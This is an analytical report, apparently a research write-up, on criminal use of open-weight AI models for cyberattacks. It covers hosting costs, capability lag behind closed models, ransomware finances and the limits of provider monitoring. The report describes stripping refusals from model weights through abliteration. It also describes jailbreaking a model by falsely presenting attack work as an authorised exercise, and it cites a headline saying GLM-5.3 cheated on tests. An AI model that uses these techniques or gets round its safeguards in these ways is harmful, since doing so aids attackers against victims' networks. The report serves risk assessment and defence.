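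Renting eight GPUs for a month costs $11,500. At $46 a run, the same money would buy 250 runs of GLM-5.2 from a host, or about eight a day. Anyone who needs fewer runs than that saves money by paying per token. An attacker who rents the GPUs anyway is mostly paying for privacy and the freedom to alter the model.

### Is a useful speed beyond most criminals?

Tom's Hardware argues that hardware may be the biggest hurdle for would-be attackers. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens on eight H200s, at 100 tokens a second, would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That cost would use up most of an OC2 budget.

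Memory speed limits how fast a private machine can run a model. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, but the set changes from token to token, so all of its parameters have to stay in memory. At 8 bits, the machine has to read about 40 GB from memory for each token it writes. Writing 100 tokens a second therefore requires reading 4,000 GB a second, which is the minimum Tom's Hardware gives for GLM-5.3. A workstation with a tenth of that memory speed would write about 10 tokens a second at best.

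But the $8,422 is the price of having the model *write* 100 million tokens, one after another. In an agent's run, most of the tokens are text the model rereads, because at each step it receives its instructions again, along with its earlier commands and their results. A host can reuse much of the computation from the previous step and charge less for the repeated text. The Executive Brief lists Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.2 as $0.26 per million tokens for repeated input, $1.40 for new input and $4.40 for output.

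These prices put a limit on how much the model wrote in AISI's runs. A cost of $46 for 100 million tokens is $0.46 per million. If *y* is the share of tokens that the model wrote, and every other token was billed at the lowest rate, then

4.40*y* + 0.26(1 − *y*) = 0.46

which gives *y* ≈ 0.048. Any new input would make the share smaller. So if AISI used the same price list, the model wrote fewer than 5 million of the 100 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that takes at most 13 and a half hours and costs about $400 on the machine that Tom's Hardware describes, plus the time needed to process the input. This is still about nine times the hosted price, but an OC2 operation could afford it many times over.

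Hosts can also provide the speed. noze's *GLM-5.3* cites 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 through a hosted service, a little faster than the machine in Tom's Hardware's example. The objection applies much more strongly to a criminal who insists on a private copy and needs it for weeks.

A Lawfare commentary takes nearly the opposite view from Tom's Hardware and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. For now, even a 4-bit copy of a 743-billion-parameter model needs more than ten times the memory of a 32 GB laptop. That scenario depends on smaller models catching up, and the attack that GLM-5.3-Flash built is some evidence that they might.

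### What can a hosted service still monitor?

A company that hosts GLM-5.3 handles every request and answer, so it can filter them, look for suspicious accounts and ban customers, much as Anthropic does with Claude. For a criminal, using a hosted open-weight model is therefore a lot like using an ordinary commercial account.

Banning a customer achieves less when the model is open-weight. If one host of GLM-5.3 bans a criminal, the criminal can use the same prompts with the same model on another host. Z.ai, the model's developer, can't see what happens on other companies' servers, and a host that competes on price has little commercial reason to pay for a team of investigators.

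A company that rents out bare GPUs sees even less. It knows who pays and how busy the machine is, but it doesn't normally read what customers type into their own software. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that privately run agents could transform cybercrime because they can help with so many parts of it. He expects criminals to run teams of agents that break into networks and spread through them with only occasional supervision.

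There is little public evidence of criminals running large open-weight models without safeguards on private machines, but we would expect little even if they were doing so. Many of the best-documented cases of criminals using AI are known because the criminals used Claude and Anthropic was monitoring its use. Somebody running GLM-5.3 on a rented machine would leave no such record, so investigators would have to infer the model's role from what the attack left on the victim's network.

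### Removing the refusals

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse openly harmful requests. *Refusal removal* means changing a model's weights so that it stops refusing. One common technique, called *abliteration*, leaves most of what the model has learned in place.

Anthropic tried running GLM-5.3 without its safeguards and published the results in September 2026 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours, which Anthropic priced at $4,400. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites a footnote estimate that a team with previous experience would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Tom's Hardware attributes the $4,400 to the smaller Flash version, so the cost for the full model is a little uncertain.

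Before its safeguards were removed, the model refused more than 90% of the requests in standard sets of harmful prompts. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that refusal rates afterward were about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. Tom's Hardware reports 6%, about the average of the three. The altered model did as well as the original on science questions, and its scores on some of the cyber tests fell by only a few percent.

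At $4,400, removing a model's refusals would use almost half of an OC2 budget, and even the experienced team's $1,200 is more than an OC1 operation has. But once one person has paid for the work and released the altered model, others can download it. Kumari reports that several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Anthropic measured the abilities of its own altered copy, though, and a stranger's copy may have lost more ability. An amateur would have trouble telling a good copy from a bad one.

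To reduce the risk, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave early access only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). This gave those partners a short head start, but it could do little to stop people from removing the refusals once the weights were released.

Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so Anthropic benefits when open weights look dangerous. That is a good reason to want an independent test. Because the weights are public, anyone with a few thousand dollars can check whether the refusals are as easy to remove as Anthropic says.

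### Do these models refuse to hack in the first place?

Open-weight models often carry out attack tasks without anyone removing their safeguards. The security company Irregular gave the official version of GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks, and it refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). AISI saw similar results with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but a few more attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

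CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). But the model appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. CAISI notes that this comparison covers only attacks made through prompts.

Training can evidently make an open-weight model fairly resistant to known jailbreaks, at least until somebody alters the weights. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models complied with 95–100% of harmful requests when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, while American models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, complied with 5–12%.

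Irregular's result seems to conflict with the refusal rate of over 90% that Anthropic measured before it altered GLM-5.3. This is probably because the two tests used different kinds of requests. The standard sets of harmful prompts consist mostly of requests for something plainly wrong. An attack scenario in a simulated network looks much like security professionals' everyday work, and a model that refused that work would be useless to them.

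In Anthropic's own simulations, GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request but complied 64% of the time when testers falsely described the work as an authorised exercise. The altered version complied every time. Fasano and colleagues report that the same approaches failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Each rate comes from only 50 attempts in an invented situation, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the direction of the differences.

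Removing refusals may therefore change less for hacking than the fall from 90% to a few percent suggests. A criminal who can pass the work off as a security test may get most of the help GLM-5.3 can give from an ordinary hosted copy, for tens of dollars a run. The altered version matters more to someone who can't keep up the pretence over a long operation, or who wants help with something no security test would include, such as a ransom note to a hospital.

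## How far do open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking?

To measure how much ability an attacker gives up by choosing an open-weight model, researchers use the *capability lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates for hacking in 2026 fall between four and seven months, though a few tests show no lag and one suggests more than eight months.

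### Computing a lag

Testers give the same tasks to an open-weight model and to a series of closed ones. They look for the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and compare release dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with the same score

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. The lag is four months if its score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and nearly seven if it matches only that of Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025.

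The figure is the lag on the day the open-weight model was released. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by mid-August the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched would be six months old. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in scores if closed models have improved a lot in the meantime.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used, because a developer may offer a model through its own service before it publishes the weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until about 28 August. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a closed model of roughly similar hacking ability, on 7 April. The lag is therefore 129 days (4.2 months) to the service and about 143 days (4.7 months) to the weights. The second figure applies to an attacker who wants a private copy, because that requires the weights.

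Counting the lag from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April makes sense for defenders, even though the model was not on general sale then, because they want to know how long an ability exists before anyone can download a model that has it.

### The government measurements

The most detailed public measurement, which AISI published in July 2026, used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

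GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model was still closest to the same closed models.

AISI also tested the models on the cyber range "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack mentioned earlier. The attack takes place on a network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months.

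On this cyber range, V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test, longer than the 4 to 7 months in AISI's headline finding.

Open-weight models may trail further on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI considers its evidence for this weaker because it has only a few cyber ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because the next step was too hard or because it lost track of a long operation. A skilled attacker could probably help the model with either problem, but a novice might not be able to.

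The lag appears to have narrowed. It was 6 to 10 months in AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI did no special tuning for these models and says it probably underestimates them slightly.

CAISI, its American counterpart, reached a similar result by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several cyber benchmarks using item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that didn't all take the same tests. An extra 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 91%. GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

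CAISI's scores on two of the benchmarks show how much closed models had improved in those four months:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CTF-Archive consists of difficult hacking puzzles. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 stages, from reproducing a crash to making the target run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution).

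For these tests, CAISI switched off the closed models' filters but not their trained refusals. A criminal with an ordinary account would face the filters too, and might get less help from Opus 4.8 than from GLM-5.2. A criminal without a jailbreak is therefore set back by at most the capability lag when using an open-weight model instead of a closed one.

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI found that the model was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

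### From no complete exploits to fifty

In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

Yet Z.ai scores Kimi K3 at 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 24.4%. Both results can be right, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. The count of complete exploits is more informative for an attacker who wants to take over a computer, since an exploit that stops halfway is of little use to them.

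By this stricter measure, GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 of 410 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. Even if every attempt were independent, chance alone would typically move the difference between two such rates by about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is only 1.5 points, so this test can't show which model is better. If they are equally good, the lag is 4.7 months, the time between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

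Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks from its own test of attacks on compiled programs. The model took full control of the program in 4% of them, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none.

Anthropic has an interest in making open weights look dangerous, but it gains nothing commercially by announcing that a free model nearly equals one it restricts. CAISI has no model to sell, and its estimate of four months supports Anthropic's result. However, national interest plays a part in CAISI's work, since it tests Chinese models under a federal plan that is also meant to gauge global competition in AI, according to TechRepublic.

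### Tests published since October

Irregular's 13 attack scenarios are harder than single tasks because each stage depends on the one before. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in these scenarios and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Kimi K3 had been the first to complete one, in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

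Help Net Security reports that closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Open-weight models trail by about eight and a half months if GLM-5.3 is comparable to GPT-5.2, and by less if it is comparable to a later closed model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve, though the tests were not identical.

A second test used PHP2Shell, a pair of real flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to another target, on an isolated machine. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. GLM-5.3 worked out how to run code locally but couldn't break into the remote target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1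 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at the first step.

This is only one task, and Hacktron works with OpenAI, so it has some interest in closed models doing well. But it would also benefit from good open-weight models, which would make its products less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, reports an earlier Hacktron test in which eight models, all run in the same software, were asked to find 15 vulnerabilities in a web application. The maintainers published the fixes after the models' training ended, so no model should have seen them. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones only narrowly. Open-weight models may therefore lag by quite different amounts at finding a flaw and at building a reliable attack on it.

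| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, January–September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6–10 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber benchmarks | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 | CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times |
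| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench | 4.7, to the weights | Anthropic |
| GLM-5.3 | 13 attack scenarios | Up to about 8.5 | Irregular |

### How the test changes the lag

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show that the size of the lag depends on the benchmark. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and trigger known flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just above Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%).

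*chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* also reports a test without a lag, in which GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on ten penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). The testers had found the vulnerabilities themselves and kept them private, so neither model could have memorised the answers. Ten is a small sample, though, and other testers might have picked cases that favoured Opus.

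Memorisation can distort tests that use public code. When Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs, it found that code GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Closed models also memorise code, so memorisation could make the lag look larger or smaller than it is.

Unequal elicitation can change the result even on the same benchmark. Bugcrowd, a security company, created ExploitBench with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports the first results. Mythos, with occasional human hints, averaged 9.90 points out of 16 (62%) and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 (34%), a gap of about 27 percentage points. In CAISI's version of the test, the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was 16.5 percentage points.

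With the hints, Mythos achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, but Anthropic recorded a complete exploit in 14% of Mythos Preview's attempts. Part of this difference may arise because the first figure is a share of flaws and the second is a share of attempts. Comparing a closed model that received hints with an open-weight model that received none would still exaggerate the open-weight model's lag.

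The right benchmark also depends on the attacker. A criminal who breaks into small firms through known flaws and weak passwords has little use for new Chrome exploits, so the narrow tasks are the better guide. ExploitBench and the long ranges matter more for an intelligence service trying to get into a well-defended network.

### From months to ability

A lag in months can be turned into a difference in ability if we assume a rate of progress. Suppose that the length of the hacking tasks closed models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4.7 months. (That this equals the lag from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 is a coincidence.) An open-weight model with a lag of *L* months can then complete tasks of this fraction of the frontier's length:

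2^(−*L*/4.7)

If the best open-weight model is four months behind the best closed one, it can manage hacking tasks 55% as long, measured by the time they take an expert. If it is seven months behind, the figure is 36%. So if the best closed model can manage a task that takes an expert 20 hours, the best open-weight model can manage one that takes about 7 to 11 hours.

The same lag matters less when progress is slower. If the frontier's task length doubles every eight months, a lag of four to seven months would leave open-weight models at 71% to 55% of that length. If the lag and the doubling time both stay constant, that percentage stays the same, but the difference in hours doubles each time the frontier's task length does.

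A weaker model that can only complete shorter tasks may still be enough for an attacker who can divide a 20-hour operation into three parts, but it may not be enough for one who needs the model to do everything.

### Can defenders plan by the lag?

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the lag this way in Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

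Developers then have to fix those vulnerabilities, which can take much of the available time. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers at the security company Calif built working PHP2Shell exploits in early August 2026, partly with AI. The PHP project released its fix on 21 October, about 11 weeks later. A lag of 4.7 months is about 20 weeks, so even if researchers found such a flaw on the first day of the lag and the fix again took 11 weeks, users would have about nine weeks to install it before open-weight models caught up. If the researchers took two months to find the flaw, users would have almost no time to install the fix.

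Some users have no fix to install. When the PHP flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to maintain software that most of the web uses. Sundararajan adds in *Black October* that volunteers did much of the patching.

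Other users don't install available fixes. Plex, which makes media server software, patched a chain of four flaws in early August, but Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that attackers were still using them in October to install cryptocurrency miners.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested how well models build exploits this way. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also used 21 Windows patches to build eight exploits that gave full control of a computer. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which also starts from a known flaw and its patch. Anyone who can run GLM-5.3 therefore probably has a similar ability, and organisations that take months to install updates are in more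 danger than they were a year ago.

Four to seven months is enough for most organisations to update supported software and take exposed administration pages off the internet. It is rarely enough to replace an old system that nobody maintains, so organisations need to start replacing those systems before the next closed model is released.

### Will the next lag be as long?

AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 repeated much of that progress by the end of August. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further, with more tasks and more computing power, and didn't need a new base model, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. By Z.ai's count, the number of tasks solved within a two-hour budget on ExploitGym, another exploit-building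 test, rose from 29 to 105. The model's ExploitBench score more than doubled in two months. Z.ai says these skills improved faster than it expected, and outsiders would have been even less able to predict the improvement.

The lag could also grow. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their best weights. Z.ai's two-week delay, though short, shows that a developer may hesitate to do so.

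Axios reports that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said the company will probably have an open-weight model that rivals Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June, so if he is right about that model, the lag will be at most 6.7 months.

It isn't clear that restricting a closed model to approved users delays its open-weight rivals. A restriction may slow competitors that train on the closed model's answers, since those answers become harder to get. But GLM-5.3 followed the restricted Mythos Preview by 4.7 months, which is within the 4 to 7 months by which AISI found open-weight models trailed closed models that anyone could buy. This is a single case, and GLM-5.3 might have arrived sooner if Mythos Preview had been on general sale.

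Restricted release makes the lag more useful to defenders. When a developer sells a model to everyone, attackers with a jailbreak or a stolen key can use it from the first day. With Mythos Preview, approved defenders had largely exclusive access for most of the 4.7-month lag, although competing closed models such as GPT-5.5 reduced that advantage.

### Has the capability already spread?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models' lag no longer matters for most crime because ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. He cites a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security company OALABS, which examined the hacker's files, found that he often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only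 ten violations of their usage policies.

Uren believes the hacker could have done the same with Qwen 3.6, a model small enough to run locally, but he offers no direct comparison. AISI's tests support a weaker claim, that an open-weight model had roughly matched the hacker's tools by June 2026. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on the long simulated attack and did better on the narrow tasks. Saxe considers GLM-5.2 a more urgent problem than Mythos because criminals can run it privately.

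Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint is more sceptical. He has seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easy GLM-5.2 is to jailbreak, but he told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware found in real attacks aren't very good. He says most criminals don't yet have the skill to massively expand their operations with AI. Axios also points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos. That is a good reason to expect less uplift for experts, but it is weak evidence about amateurs.

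*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, based on Kimi K3's failure to build a complete exploit. The following month, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had built 50 complete exploits, which makes that argument much weaker.

Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

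The writer Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more attacks but no sudden change in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out.

A run of serious security incidents known as "Black October" followed, including PHP2Shell and a maximum-severity flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by his claim but is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. He also stresses that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could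 steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

Black October doesn't settle the question about open-weight models, because researchers used closed models to find several of the best-known flaws. Lambert's original evidence was also weak, because a month is a short time to build a criminal operation around a new model, and attackers who run one privately leave no record with a provider.

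The attacks on PHP have been smaller than many people feared. Cloudflare saw millions of attempts, but Hacktron found far fewer confirmed break-ins, probably in part because attackers have to adapt the exploit to each target. In the most serious confirmed campaign, attackers took control of 24 firewalls in four countries. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The security company Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers, but no direct evidence that a model had written the exploit.

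## Where do well-funded ransomware groups stand between states and petty criminals?

A large ransomware group can afford to run an open-weight model on rented machines, remove its refusals and train it further on the group's own code. It can't afford to train a frontier model, and it probably can't steal one. But the models that investigators could identify such groups using in 2026 were ones a petty criminal could also buy.

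### How the business works

Most large groups sell *ransomware as a service*. A core team writes the program that locks victims' files. The team also runs the payment portal and the leak site, where the group publishes data from victims who don't pay. Affiliates carry out the attacks and keep most of the ransom. Some affiliates buy access to a company's network from an initial access broker, a hacker who breaks in and sells the access.

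*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) traced how the Conti group divided its ransoms. From 17 of 32 known payment addresses, the money went directly to two wallets in exact percentages. The core group's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%.

Victims paid ransomware groups about $820 million in 2025, according to the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, cited in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects that total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. Its 2024 figure grew in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million, so the two years may turn out about equal. The share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28% in 2025, but groups claimed 50% more attacks.

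The median payment was $59,565. An affiliate who keeps 80% of that earns about $47,700 from one victim, nearly five times the whole budget of an OC2 operation.

According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, the top ten groups accounted for 71% of the victims named on leak sites that quarter. If they also received 71% of $820 million, they would average about $58 million a year each, and a 20% share would leave each group's core about $12 million. These estimates are rough because leak sites mostly name victims who haven't paid.

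### Inside Conti and Black Basta

In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher leaked more than 168,000 of Conti's internal messages. Gray and colleagues used them to trace $104.4 million in likely ransoms, including $26.5 million that they attribute to Ryuk, Conti's predecessor. They also found $31.2 million in expenses, mostly salaries. The security company BreachQuest estimated that Conti spent about $6 million on pay, tools and services between January 2021 and February 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year*. The two estimates cover different periods and wallets.

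One Conti manager listed 81 people with a combined payroll of $146,294 a month, an average of about $1,800 each. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, though some programmers made $5,000 to $10,000. Conti had separate departments for programming, testing, servers, reverse engineering, hacking and human resources.

Conti's headcount was closer to RAND's OC4 (100 people) than to OC3 (ten), and even BreachQuest's estimate of its spending is six times the OC3 budget. But RAND's levels describe single operations, and Conti spread its staff and money over many attacks. It also lacked the state resources that RAND includes at OC4. For access to AI models, though, the group's total budget matters more than what it spends on one victim, because the whole group can share a model, unlike most of an attack's costs.

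Black Basta, which Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* describes as a rebranded Conti, suffered a similar leak in February 2025. The roughly 200,000 messages date from September 2023 to September 2024. According to *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025), the group is said to have extorted over $100 million. It appears to have had two offices in Moscow and to have spent about $2,000 a week on their kitchens.

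Black Basta paid for good tools. One programmer had worked for two years on Breaker, the group's private software for controlling victims' computers. The group also rented IcedID, a program for installing other malware, for about $4,000 a month. When the seller of a similar program offered a year's exclusive use for $1 million, the group chose to rent it for a few months instead.

Black Basta's leader, known as GG, bought ChatGPT accounts on an online marketplace and shared the logins. Members used ChatGPT to fix code, rewrite malware that security products had detected, and compose formal letters in English. When an employee of a victim company noticed that somebody had connected to his computer, the hacker had ChatGPT write a message about a routine technical inspection and told colleagues that "the guy calmed down". GG got access to a model the same way a small-time fraudster would, although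 the messages end before open-weight models were only months behind the frontier at hacking.

### What would the money buy?

The table compares the cost of a private model with RAND's $1 million limit for an OC3 operation and with the lower estimate of Conti's spending over 14 months, which is $6 million.

| Purchase | Cost | Share of $1 million | Share of $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a model's refusals | $4,400 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
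| Eight rented GPUs for a year | $140,000–266,000 | 14–27% | 2–4% |
| Fine-tuning | $75,000–500,000 | 8–50% | 1–8% |
| One engineer for a year | $120,000 | 12% | 2% |
| 5,000 long agent runs with GLM-5.2 | $230,000 | 23% | 4% |

The fine-tuning figure is Sysdig's estimate of what a business would pay to rebuild a fine-tuned model, including several training runs and the engineers' time, as reported in SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*. The engineer's pay is the $10,000 a month that Conti's best-paid programmers earned. A machine-learning specialist might want much more, but even $50,000 a month would be $600,000 a year, a tenth of the $6 million.

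Everything in the table would cost about $570,000 to $1.1 million. That is most or all of an OC3 operation's budget, but a tenth to a fifth of the lower estimate of Conti's spending.

For this money, the group could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own code, manuals and notes from past attacks. The model might then make fewer mistakes with private tools such as Breaker, which would not appear in the public code it was originally trained on. But the group could get some of this benefit almost for free by giving an ordinary model the manual. It is unclear how much fine-tuning would add to that.

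A model isn't always better value than cheap labour, either. Conti's testers had to check its malware against Windows Defender about every four hours, because Microsoft kept updating the antivirus program. A tester's monthly pay of $1,000 to $2,000 would buy only 22 to 43 long runs of GLM-5.2. The same pay would buy at least 840 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model might not be able to do the work.

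Training a frontier model is far beyond such a group. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reportedly cost $78 million to train. That is about as much as all the income that Gray and colleagues traced to Conti itself, and affiliates took most of that income. The group would also need to recruit a large research team and rent an enormous amount of computing power without attracting attention.

Theft of a model is harder to rule out, because these groups already steal data. ITPro's *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* describes a ransomware affiliate, Azazel, who took more than 6 terabytes from an AI company. The full-precision weights of a 743-billion-parameter model take up about 1.5 terabytes, so Azazel could evidently have copied and stored them. But nothing suggests that the stolen data included a leading model, and a frontier developer has much more reason than most companies to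 protect its weights. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies, never reached the unreleased Claude model, though a group with an accomplice inside a developer might do better.

### Why don't groups spend more on AI?

Well-funded ransomware groups still make hundreds of millions of dollars a year with their existing methods. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, less than the cost of ten long GLM-5.2 runs. A group that can buy access for that price has little reason to build a model that breaks in. Axios lists this lack of incentive among the barriers to criminal use of AI, along with cost and restricted access, but researchers told Axios that all three were starting to fall. The low payment rate may give groups a new incentive, since they now have to attack more companies to earn the same amount.

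Skilled staff are also hard to find. Krebs on Security reports that Conti's human resources department spent thousands of dollars a month on job sites and had already opened 25–30% of the relevant CVs on one of them. Recruiters often hid the nature of the work from applicants. After police took down Qakbot, a program Black Basta used to infect computers, the group needed a year to develop a successor. GG blamed the delay on the replacement programmer, who was less able. Someone who can adapt a large language model also has good prospects of finding legal work.

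Renting machines to run a model leaves evidence that could help the police. After an attack on the American hospital network Ascension in May 2024 drew more attention than Black Basta wanted, GG ordered the office to replace its SIM cards, VPNs and servers. A group that replaces its servers can copy a model's weights to a new machine, but each rental involves another large payment and another company that might help the police. If the group used its own code and notes for training, the machine would also hold those, so a seizure could expose much of the business. The Record reports that American and European authorities have sanctioned or charged the people behind several hosting companies that ransomware groups used.

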